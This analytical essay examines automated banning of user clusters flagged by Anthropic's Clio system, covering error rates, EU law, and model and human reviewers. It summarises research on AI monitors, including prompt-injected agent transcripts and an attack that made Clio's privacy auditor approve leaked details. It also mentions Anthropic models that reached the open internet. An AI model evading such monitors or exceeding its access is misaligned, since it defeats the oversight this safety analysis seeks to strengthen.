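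The word "currently" leaves Anthropic free to change the rule, and "solely" allows software to act on a cluster combined with other evidence, such as a payment card that a banned account also used. The rule also covers only clusters. Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, so software probably made most of those decisions on other grounds.

Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn or repeated the rule. Its November 2025 help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, mentions a separate safety version of Clio and refers readers to the 2024 paper. A 2026 Anthropic document still cites that paper as the detailed description of the renamed system. Neither the help page nor the 2026 document discusses automated penalties, so they are only weak evidence that the practice is unchanged.

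### Similarity is not guilt

A cluster is evidence that people made similar requests, but whether they broke a rule can depend on who they are, whether their accounts are connected, and what they do with the answers.

In the 2024 spam network, for example, the violation was the coordination between accounts rather than any single request. Someone with a real blog on the same subject could have asked for the same search keywords and ended up in the same cluster.

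The accounts in the role-play network all used the same complex prompt, which is a more distinctive feature. But people share prompts online, so someone who copied this one from a forum would have looked like part of the network. Anthropic also rarely bans an account for one explicit conversation, so banning everyone in the cluster would have been too harsh even for some people who broke a rule.

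Security work is even harder to judge, because companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and these testers ask many of the same questions as criminals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals more freedom to use Claude for this work. Individual applicants show a government ID, and organizations supply their business registration. A company's in-house team that wants to simulate attacks with Claude must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. A conversation summary would rarely include any of this information, and a criminal could invent it.

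One cluster can also contain both offenders and innocent people. Most members of a cluster named "Write urgent messages from relatives who need money" might be running a scam, but the name would also accurately describe requests from a bank employee preparing a fraud awareness course, a novelist, or somebody who really is stranded abroad without a wallet.

A newly discovered pattern has no measured error rate, because nobody has labeled examples of it yet. For a familiar harm, a provider can collect examples, have people label them and count how often its detector is wrong. Clio's 84% accuracy on concerning conversations can't substitute for that error rate, because it doesn't measure how many people in a suspicious cluster broke a rule.

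A quick check of the new cluster would still leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 25 of its 100 accounts are innocent and a reviewer opens ten at random. There is about a 5% chance that all ten will be abusive, and the reviewer might then wrongly conclude that all 100 are.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The problem gets much worse when a provider applies the same procedure to thousands of clusters. In an invented example, a provider has 5,000 clusters of 100 accounts each, and 10 of the clusters are abusive. A model flags 95% of the abusive clusters but also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Each abusive cluster contains 90 offending accounts, and for simplicity, there are none elsewhere.

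The average results would be:

| | Clusters | Flagged clusters | Accounts in flagged clusters | Offenders among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 10 | 9.5 | 950 | 855 |
| Harmless | 4,990 | 99.8 | 9,980 | 0 |
| Total | 5,000 | 109.3 | 10,930 | 855 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.3 flagged clusters (just under 9%) are abusive. If the provider banned every account in the flagged clusters, it would remove 855 offenders and 10,075 innocent people, so about 8% of the banned accounts would have broken the rules.

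Cluster purity is the share of accounts in a flagged cluster that really broke the rules. In this example, it is 90% in the abusive clusters and zero in the harmless ones. The share of all banned accounts that broke the rules is:

S = q · πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of clusters that are abusive (0.002), r is the share of abusive clusters that the model flags (0.95), f is the share of harmless clusters that it wrongly flags (0.02), and q is the purity of the abusive clusters (0.9). Changing one input at a time gives these results:

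| Change | Accounts banned | Share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,930 | 7.8% |
| The model flags every abusive cluster | 10,980 | 8.2% |
| Every account in an abusive cluster is an offender | 10,930 | 8.7% |
| The model wrongly flags 1% of harmless clusters | 5,940 | 14.4% |
| The model wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless clusters | 1,948 | 43.9% |
| 100 clusters are abusive instead of 10 | 19,300 | 44.3% |

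The share of bans that are mistakes depends mainly on how often the model flags harmless clusters and how common abusive clusters are. Catching more abuse, or having fewer innocent people in the abusive clusters, barely lowers that share. False flags matter far more because nearly all the innocent people are in harmless clusters that the model flagged by mistake. A provider looking for unanticipated harms does not know how common abusive clusters are, so it cannot calculate in advance how many of its bans would be mistakes.

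The provider could set a stricter threshold for flagging. If the model then caught half of the abusive clusters and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, the provider would ban about 1,000 accounts. About 55% of those bans would still be wrong, and half of the offenders would keep their accounts. A second model could help by rejecting false flags, as long as it did not make the same mistakes as the first.

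More accurate flagging also would not separate the innocent people in a cluster from the offenders. Even if the model made no mistakes, banning everyone in the 10 abusive clusters would remove 100 innocent people along with 900 offenders. To avoid that, the provider has to judge accounts individually.

The assumed 2% error rate lies between the false-positive rates of Brown and colleagues' monitor (1.47%) and Magnet (about 3.6%), so it is not especially pessimistic. But neither study measured the flagging of whole clusters, and a real provider's rate could be much lower or higher.

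A model that misjudges a cluster may also be wrong about everyone with the same hobby, job or language, whereas a classifier that misjudges a single conversation harms one user. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's 2024 safety classifiers had wrongly flagged several whole clusters of programming questions related to security or networking. If such flags had triggered bans, many people in one profession could have lost their accounts at once. Tamkin and colleagues cite their tests of Clio's accuracy across languages as a partial safeguard against unfair enforcement, but those tests did not cover harmful requests.

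### The case for acting automatically

One serious argument for letting software act anyway is that harm continues while a case waits for review. If each of 100 spam accounts produces 500 web pages a day, a three-day wait allows 150,000 more pages. In a fraud case, more people may lose their savings each day. Offenders who know that reviews take three days can also plan around the delay by opening new accounts every two days.

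Another argument against requiring a person to decide every case is that the provider might never get to most of them. If Anthropic's staff had spent just five minutes on each of its bans in the first half of 2026, the company would have needed more than 650 people reviewing cases eight hours a day, with no days off.

Automation can also protect privacy. If staff in the example above opened 10 accounts from each flagged cluster, they would look into about 1,090 accounts. Roughly 1,000 of these would belong to innocent people, whose conversations might cover their health, finances or marriages. Software could ban accounts without any employee reading the conversations. Human review also does not guarantee fairness, because people make mistakes, get tired and treat similar cases differently.

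We can weigh these benefits against the cost of mistakes. Let H be the harm that the provider prevents by banning one offender immediately, and let C be the cost to one innocent person of losing an account. In the example, automatic bans do more good than harm if:

855 × H > 10,075 × C

H would therefore have to be about 12 times as large as C. Blog spam is unlikely to meet that standard, since one more spam account does fairly little damage. A fraud ring that takes thousands of dollars from each victim might meet it. For help with a biological weapon, H could be so large that the number of innocent people hardly matters.

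The risk of further harm while a case awaits review is a reason to act quickly, but a temporary suspension would prevent the same harm during the wait and would harm an innocent user much less than a permanent ban. A ban adds protection only after the suspension would have ended, and by then a reviewer could have looked at the case. An automated permanent ban therefore makes sense mainly when no review is likely.

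This depends on the provider having enough reviewers. With too few, a suspension that would have been a one-day inconvenience could last two months, which is close to a ban. Even with enough reviewers, 10,075 innocent people would temporarily lose access, so the provider would need a better reason than a suspicious name to suspend an entire cluster.

### Matching the action to the evidence

A provider has many options besides doing nothing and banning everyone. The weaker the evidence is, the easier the action should be to undo:

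| Action | Likely effect on an innocent user | How the provider can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the cluster for review | None at first, but staff may later read private conversations | Delete the record, though staff cannot unread what they saw |
| Slow the account down | Longer waits | Remove the limit |
| Refuse one request | One task fails | Allow the request after a check |
| Answer with a weaker model | A worse answer | Rerun the request on the stronger model |
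| Suspend the account | No access for hours or days | Restore access, though the user may have missed a deadline |
| Ban the account | Permanent loss of access | Reverse the ban, usually after an appeal |

Logging is the only one of these actions that a flagged cluster can justify almost by itself. Slowing accounts down may also be reasonable if the accounts in the cluster appear to be automated, since a limit that stops a program from making thousands of requests would hardly affect a person typing a few.

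Answering with a weaker model can be contentious when users don't know about it, even though it seems mild because they still get an answer. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that sent some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page safety document, and AI researchers criticized it in June 2026 when they found out.

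The day after the release, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and that developers who connect their own software to Claude would get a reason when it refused a request. The company apologized and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff." It kept the restriction, citing its ban on using Claude to build competing AI systems and a concern that foreign adversaries could use Claude to catch up with the United States.

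The safeguard applied to single requests rather than clusters, but a provider that secretly downgraded everyone in a flagged cluster would have the same problem. Users can't object to a downgrade they don't know about. They may also trust a poor answer because they think it came from the better model, and a researcher testing Fable 5 might publish results that describe Opus 4.8. Secrecy does keep offenders from learning how they were detected. That could justify keeping the exact trigger secret, but it is a weaker reason to hide the downgrade from thousands of people who are probably innocent.

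A refusal is also easier to correct when the user has a way to regain access. Anthropic admits that its cybersecurity safeguards block some legitimate work, even for people it has verified. As of October 2026, it aimed to decide applications for the lowest level of its verification program within two days. For the next level, which covers people who carry out simulated attacks, it aimed for two weeks, but reviews were taking longer because of high demand. A blocked tester could lose a contract in that time, but could still use Claude for everything else.

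Providers can also warn users before taking further action, as OpenAI says it may do in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. OpenAI counts these warnings as suspensions in its published data, so the totals include people who may never have lost access.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

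The GDPR has no general exemption for AI services, so Article 22 could apply to automatic bans from Claude or ChatGPT if losing the account affects the user significantly enough. A freelance programmer who cannot finish a client's project has a stronger claim than somebody who sometimes asks for recipes. Slowing an account down for an hour would probably not count. A provider might argue that it needs automatic bans to fulfill its contracts with other users, but Article 22's contract exception concerns the contract with the person it banned.

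The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in April 2023, when it ruled in favor of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated. The drivers had lost a source of income, so the ruling does not settle how Article 22 applies to somebody who loses access to a chatbot. But it suggests that a provider cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. An employee who read 109 cluster names and clicked "ban" after each one would probably not be making a meaningful human decision.

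The EU is considering changes to Article 22, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states preferred to keep the prohibition. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps it but makes the contract exception easier to use, because a company would not have to prove that only software could have made the decision.

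These changes are not yet law. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White, October 2026) reported that the member states had agreed on their position, but the European Parliament had not. The two sides still had to negotiate a final text.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a more specific rule, but it applies only once a user complains. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* sets out Article 20(6), which requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints and forbids them to make those decisions solely by automated means. The rule does not forbid a platform to impose the initial ban automatically. Under Article 17 of the *Digital Services Act*, hosting services, which store information for their users, must also give a statement of reasons when they restrict an account over its content, and similarity to other people's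 conversations would be a poor reason.

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets users challenge moderation decisions, may not cover most conversations with an AI assistant. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for users and, at their request, makes it available to the public, and an ordinary chat is private. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the law covers only some aspects of Claude.ai. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT along with more public services, such as its catalog of custom chatbots and its developer forum. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but doesn't specify which.

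The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this designation. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT works as a search engine because it can search the web in response to users' prompts, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* by the law firm Burges Salmon. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, including risk assessments and independent audits.

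The designation may do little for somebody who loses a ChatGPT account by mistake, because Article 20(6) refers only to platforms and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, unlike Reddit and Roblox, which it classified as platforms. Anthropic does not face the extra duties, since it reported in late 2025 that its EU user numbers were well below the threshold of 45 million a month. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore looks like the more promising basis for demanding that a person decide on a ban over private conversations.

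## How reliable a model is as reviewer of flagged clusters

A provider could have a second model check each flagged cluster before anyone acts on it. This would be fast and cheap, but its usefulness depends on what the second model reads and how often it repeats the mistakes of the model that flagged the cluster.

### What the reviewing model reads

In the simplest setup, the reviewing model reads the cluster's name, its description and some of the conversation summaries. Another model wrote all of these, and the reviewer doesn't see the conversations themselves. If a summary mentions a request to unlock somebody else's phone but leaves out that the phone belonged to the user's late mother, the reviewer can't recover that detail.

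Clio's labels are also biased toward describing harm, partly because the prompts for naming the higher levels of the hierarchy include a slight preference for names that do so. The prompt for the lowest level has no such preference, but it does include an instruction not to hesitate to describe harmful topics specifically. Anthropic also attributes the bias to Claude's tendency to name a problem, even a minor one, when asked to describe harms. For example, Claude may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the answer contained no hedging.

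This bias does little damage during a search, because an analyst can open an alarming cluster and then dismiss it. It matters more if a reviewer relies on the label. For example, a cluster might contain 100 conversations about renting a home, in eight of which the user asks how to fake a pay slip. If the cluster is named "Falsify rental documents and give uncredentialed legal advice," a model that reads only the name will probably confirm a violation, and it will be wrong about 92 of the conversations.

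*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports a similar problem with monitors, which are models that rate how suspicious an AI agent's activity looks. In one design, one model summarized the untrusted text and another gave the verdict. This design gave about a quarter of the harmless transcripts the highest possible suspicion score, and a follow-up check suggested that the summary had primed the second model to expect harm. Another design, in which one model copied out relevant quotations and another scored them, caught 93% of the harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

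This suggests that a reviewing model should see original passages, though it was not a controlled comparison of summaries and quotations. In a safety run, the provider can trace a cluster back to its conversations, so it could supply those passages. Having a model read them would also expose users less than having an employee do so.

### What the concern score can and cannot support

Clio already includes a simple form of model review, the concern score. The model rates each conversation on this scale:

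| Score | Meaning | Example given to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not concerning | A friendly chat about favorite books |
| 2 | Slightly concerning but probably harmless | A heated but civil political debate |
| 3 | Moderately concerning and may deserve a closer look | A controversial discussion that could escalate |
| 4 | Very concerning and probably needs review | A conversation about possible self-harm |
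| 5 | Extremely concerning and needs immediate review | An explicit threat of violence |

The scale describes how urgently somebody should look at a conversation, not whether the user broke a rule. Somebody who writes about wanting to hurt themselves would probably score 4 without breaking any rule. A request for search keywords from the 2024 spam network would probably score 1.

To test the score, Tamkin and colleagues had people rate the 200 conversations they had used to check Clio's summaries, half of them random and half flagged by safety tools. The Spearman correlation between the human and model scores was 0.84. This statistic replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks agree:

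ρ = cov(R(x), R(y)) / (σ_R(x) · σ_R(y))

Here R(x) and R(y) are the ranks of the human and model scores, cov is their covariance, and each σ is a standard deviation. A value of 1 means the human and the model put the conversations in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

A model can rank conversations well and still be a poor basis for a penalty. Suppose people give ten conversations the scores 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and a model scores each one a point higher. The order is identical, so the correlation is 1. But if the provider suspended every account with a score of at least 4, it would suspend two accounts using the human scores and five using the model's.

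Tamkin and colleagues chose a rank correlation because they used the scores to compare conversations with one another. They did not publish how often the model gave the same score as a person, or how often its 4s and 5s were too high. A provider would need to know both before setting a threshold.

The mix of flagged and random conversations probably also raised the model's score of 0.84. If people had rated every flagged conversation above every random one, with no ties, a model that could tell the two halves apart but ordered each half at random would have scored about 0.75. This comparison is rough, because the real ratings had many ties and some of the flagged conversations may have been harmless. Still, it suggests that 0.84 is weaker evidence of how well the model ranks conversations within a suspicious cluster, where nearly all of them may look alike.

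More recent models can also score material higher or lower than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several models with human raters on essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, three inexpensive general models each gave lower scores on average than people did. On the essays, these models matched the human score only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual human raters matched the average of the others 51% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that weren't in the instructions. A provider's reviewers may have such conventions too, so the provider should check any score threshold against their decisions.

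### When two models make the same mistake

A second check helps most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose each of two models misses 10% of abusive clusters, and a cluster escapes only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(model A misses) × P(model B misses, given that A missed)

Models A and B might each catch 900 of 1,000 abusive clusters when tested alone. If their errors are independent, both would miss the same 10 clusters (0.10 × 0.10, or 1%). If model B repeats 60% of model A's misses, both would miss the same 60 (0.10 × 0.60, or 6%).

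Shared mistakes also weaken a reviewer whose job is to reject false flags. In the invented example of 5,000 clusters, a model flagged 9.5 abusive clusters and 99.8 harmless ones on average. Suppose a reviewing model confirms 95% of the abusive clusters it receives and, if tested on all harmless clusters, would wrongly flag 2% of them, just as the first model does:

| | Abusive clusters still flagged | Harmless clusters still flagged | Share that are abusive |
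|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 9.5 | 99.8 | 9% |
| Reviewer with independent errors | 9.0 | 2.0 | 82% |
| Reviewer that repeats 60% of the false flags | 9.0 | 59.9 | 13% |

There is good evidence that language models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. (The 60% in the example is instead how often the reviewer fails on a case that the other model got wrong.) More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

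Adding more models may not solve the problem. In a test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models consistently share an error, their answers may not contradict each other in a way that reveals it.

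The study by Rao and Callison-Burch is closer to cluster review because its models judged text instead of answering exam questions. It included two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted answer but no explanation. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the general models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and about 48%. The researchers had expected that decision models and general models might make different errors because their designs differ so much.

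Using more expensive models or more reasoning did not change this pattern. Sending Jev's or the Decider's uncertain cases to a general model saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the thresholds using the correct answers.

None of these studies tested the review of misuse clusters, so the true overlap could be lower or higher than in the example. In cluster review, two models may also make the same mistake because they read the same misleading label. Giving the reviewer the original conversations might fix this, but choosing a reviewer from another company would not. A provider could measure the overlap by having people judge a set of clusters and counting how often the reviewer is also wrong about those the first model misjudged.

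### What happened to the privacy auditor under attack

Clio's privacy auditor, which checks cluster descriptions for private information, is also a model that reviews another model's text. Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 1,237 examples, and it was right 98% of the time, making about 25 mistakes. Of the examples, 607 were acceptable descriptions from real clusters. The researchers and their models created the other 630 by adding invented private details to acceptable descriptions.

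The auditor did far worse on descriptions that an attacker had manipulated. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio and collected 163 descriptions from which they had confidently extracted an invented patient's illness. The auditor flagged none of them and gave 57.7% the best possible privacy score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more powerful than some of the models they used as auditors, also flagged none.

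The attack also worked outside medical conversations. In a separate test with Claude models, the researchers recovered secret access keys from 56 of 100 invented programming requests. They did not report how the auditor rated those results.

The auditor's prompt may partly explain the failure. It focuses on names, places and other identifying details, and the auditor's stated reasons for high scores were often that a description contained no names and that ages and genders are common information. But a neighbor might identify somebody from an age, a gender and a few symptoms, even though a stranger could not. The auditor could therefore have followed its prompt reasonably well and still approved a serious leak. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the Clio paper promises broader protection than the prompt describes.

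Anthropic's external audit was more reassuring. Researchers at Imperial College London tried to identify users from the pilot's clusters and failed. They knew how the clustering worked and had $1,000 in Claude credits, with the offer of more. But they had to work from the finished clusters, which Anthropic's staff had also checked by hand, and could not add conversations of their own.

Anthropic considers that kind of interference impractical, partly because it publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, be grouped into the right cluster, and get past automated and human review.

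Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot gives more people a motive and an opportunity, because outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. They also cite Anthropic's threat reports as evidence that malicious groups can hold very large numbers of conversations with Claude. They think an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most practical one.

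The audit remains good evidence that the published clusters did not expose identifiable users to an outsider, even though the attack strongly suggests that the model auditor cannot be relied on against manipulation. The attack matters more for misuse review, because a spammer also has a reason to make a cluster look harmless. A provider cannot infer from a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary examples how it will perform against someone trying to mislead it.

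### How the question changes the answer

A reviewing model can also fail by answering the wrong question. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In others, the harmful instruction came from an outside source, such as an email the agent read.

The researchers gave the same model, Gemma 4 26B, two versions of a monitoring task. In both, it could read the whole transcript up to the current point. One version asked about the intent of the tasks taken together, and the other asked about the assistant's current action. The results were:

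| | Question about overall intent | Question about the assistant's action |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, split-up tasks | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| AUC, planted instructions | 0.521 | 0.985 |
| Recall at 10% false positives, split-up tasks | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Recall at 10% false positives, planted instructions | Not achievable | 99.7% |

AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Changing the question barely affected AUC for the split-up tasks, but for the planted instructions AUC ranged from near 0.5 to near 1 depending on the question.

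The reason is that both the harmful and the harmless transcripts in that group contained a planted instruction. They differed in whether the agent obeyed it, so a monitor looking for harmful intent found it in both. Cluster review has the same difficulty. A model asked whether search keywords are harmful would clear the 2024 spam network. It might flag the network if it were asked whether the accounts seem to act together and could see the evidence.

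Finding the right question can take time. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the company's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. A provider that has just discovered an unfamiliar kind of misuse may have to act sooner, with an untested question.

### Why recall needs a false-positive rate

Recall means little by itself, because a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Pramod and colleagues therefore report how much harm each monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The intent monitor could not meet that limit on the planted instructions, because its scores were so high that even the strictest useful threshold flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts.

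They avoid the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, because it depends on how common harm is in the test. A monitor with 94.3% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of about 90% and an F1 score of 92% if half of the transcripts are harmful. If one in 1,000 is harmful, the same monitor's precision falls below 1% and its F1 score to about 2%. A provider that saw only the first F1 score would badly overestimate how useful the monitor would be in ordinary traffic.

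A 10% limit on the false positive rate is also generous. It would allow 499 false flags across 4,990 harmless clusters. Earlier work on monitoring untrusted AI agents, which Pramod and colleagues cite, set aside only 2% of transcripts for expensive human review.

The benchmark also shows how monitors treat requests that the assistant refused. The researchers copied harmful transcripts up to the first harmful step and had the assistant refuse there instead. With most models, monitors that were supposed to judge the assistant's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals. Those flags are mistakes if the goal is to find harmful actions by the assistant. But somebody who repeatedly asks for malware may be breaking the provider's rules even if the assistant refuses every request, so a reviewer needs instructions that specify whether to judge the attempt or the result.

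These transcripts were artificial, and nobody designed them to fool a particular monitor. The benchmark also scored single transcripts, so its recall figures should not be applied to clusters.

### What models can already take over

Better models make better reviewers when they have a suitable question. The researchers ran the same benchmark on several sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of models with downloadable weights. On the planted instructions, the question about the assistant's action had an AUC of 0.81 with the smallest model and 0.98 with the largest. The question about overall intent scored between 0.58 and 0.71 at every size, so a larger model did not make up for a poor question.

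There is also evidence that models can learn to score as well as people. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, the Decider matched the human score on 51.0% of the essay ratings, and human raters matched one another on 51.4%. Jev's best result was about 15%. The Decider did worse on other material, including whole dialogues, where it fell well behind human raters.

Sorting is the clearest task to give a model, because it requires a good order, not a fair threshold. If the model lists the most worrying clusters first, a moderate error only delays the review of a case. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the decision models' confidence was usually lower where they were wrong, so a provider could send uncertain cases to a person first.

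The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched these transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. A two-stage search selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for closer review, and the company used its own models to help work out what had happened. No team could have read all 481 million. But Anthropic found one January incident only in August, so being able to search this much text does not guarantee that a provider will start looking in time.

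Models can also gather evidence by quoting passages relevant to a suspected violation, but they are less reliable at finding exactly where harm begins. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the quotation-based monitor first raised a flag between the first harmful step and the end of the task in only about half of the split-up tasks. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that had not yet caused harm. A person who receives such quotations should therefore also read the surrounding text.

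Finally, a model can dismiss obviously mistaken flags. If it opens the conversations in a cluster labeled "uncredentialed legal advice" and finds tenants asking how to get a deposit back, nobody needs to investigate them. Even the reviewer that repeated 60% of the false flags in the example would cut the clusters awaiting human review from about 109 to 69.

A model may dismiss an abusive cluster, and no user will appeal the dismissal. The provider can limit this risk by having people check a random sample of dismissed clusters. If they check 50 and find no abuse, it is unlikely that more than about 6% of the dismissals were wrong. A few hundred dismissals could still include several abusive clusters, so a provider worried about a severe harm would need a much larger sample.

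## What human reviewers do with a flagged cluster

After a model has filtered out the obvious false alarms, people decide what to do about the remaining clusters. Anthropic and OpenAI have described how their staff review flagged accounts and conversations, and a similar procedure would work for clusters.

### From a flag to a decision

Suppose a model flags a cluster of 1,000 accounts named "Write urgent messages from relatives who need money." An authorized reviewer could take these steps:

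1. Read the cluster's description and decide whether the activity would break a rule if the description were accurate.
2. Open the conversations that the model cited as evidence.
3. Open a random sample of the rest.
4. Look at what the accounts in the sample have done over time and whether they seem to act together.
5. Dismiss the case, watch it, warn the users, ban them or refer them to the police.

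The first three steps follow the procedure Sumers and colleagues describe for reports on single accounts. The fourth is closer to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which explains that reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behavior over time because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. Anthropic also compares unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical use. In our example, the fourth step might distinguish a novelist who has worked on the same book for months from 50 accounts that were all opened on the same morning and sent nearly identical requests.

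OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flag, give it a lower priority or pass it on for a more detailed investigation. If they ban a user, the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Watching without acting is reasonable when the evidence is weak and the likely harm is small, but it is a poor choice for a suspected scam because the victims keep losing money while the provider waits.

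### Why the reviewer needs a random sample

If 40 of a cluster's 1,000 accounts belong to scammers, the model could cite five of them, and a reviewer who opened only those five would find a scam every time. A random sample of 30 accounts would contain about one scammer on average, and the reviewer would see that most of the cluster is innocent.

The reviewer should sample accounts rather than conversations, because the provider bans accounts. If one spammer wrote 900 of a cluster's 1,000 conversations and 100 other people wrote one each, about 27 of 30 randomly chosen conversations would be spam, even though 100 of the 101 accounts are innocent.

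A sample in which every account is an offender still leaves some doubt about the others. Let p be the share of innocent accounts in a large cluster. The chance that n randomly chosen accounts are all offenders is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that remains plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all 30 accounts in a sample are offenders, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the cluster's purity is above about 90%. Higher purity takes a much larger sample:

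| Accounts checked, all offenders | Purity is probably above | Innocent accounts that could remain among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 2,600 |
| 30 | 90% | 950 |
| 100 | 97% | 300 |
| 300 | 99% | 100 |

Even one innocent account among the 30 would lower the figure from 90% to about 85%. Small clusters are slightly easier to judge from a sample, since 30 accounts are a large part of a cluster of 100, but the reviewer could check all 100.

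The last row shows why even a large sample is a weak basis for banning a whole group. Checking 300 accounts at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, and banning all 10,000 could still affect 100 innocent people whom the sample can't identify.

The provider can do better by finding out what sets the offenders apart. If the scammers all used the same template and sent it within minutes of one another, the provider could select only the accounts that did both, draw a new random sample from those, and ban them all if the sample confirmed they were scammers. The reviewer chose those criteria to fit the first sample, so a new one is needed to test them.

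These figures also assume that the reviewer judges every account correctly. If s is the chance that the reviewer clears an innocent account, the largest plausible share of innocent accounts rises to roughly 3/(n × s). When s is one half, a sample of 30 apparent offenders implies only that purity is above about 81%. If the reviewer accepts every accusation, s is zero and the sample provides no information.

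### How reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers accept mistaken accusations partly because they defer to the computer. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

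A reviewer who reads a model's summary before opening any conversations may accept it too readily. To check for this, the provider could ask some reviewers to judge a random sample of the conversations before reading the summary, or insert a few deliberately wrong summaries and count how many the reviewers accept. If reviewers approve nearly everything, their involvement may be too slight to meet legal requirements for a real human decision.

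Reviewers may also overlook real abuse because most flags are false. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading conversations is a different task, so these rates may not carry over, but a reviewer who has dismissed 99 harmless cases could easily expect the next one to be harmless too. Adding known cases of abuse to the queue would make abuse less rare there and let the provider measure how much of it reviewers miss.

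Fatigue probably makes both problems worse. In the earlier invented example, a model flagged about 109 of 5,000 clusters. Checking 30 accounts in each would take one person about 14 weeks at ten minutes per account. A reviewer with that much work might well stop reading after the first few conversations.

People also disagree with one another. In the essay ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch studied, an individual rater matched the average of the others only about half the time. A provider could give the same cases to two reviewers separately, but high agreement can be misleading. If each reviewer dismissed a random 90% of cases without reading them, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). It is more informative to measure agreement on the cases that at least one reviewer wanted to act on.

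The work can also harm the reviewers. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US content moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Summaries can spare people who review AI usage some of the worst material, but someone still has to read the original conversations before deciding a serious case.

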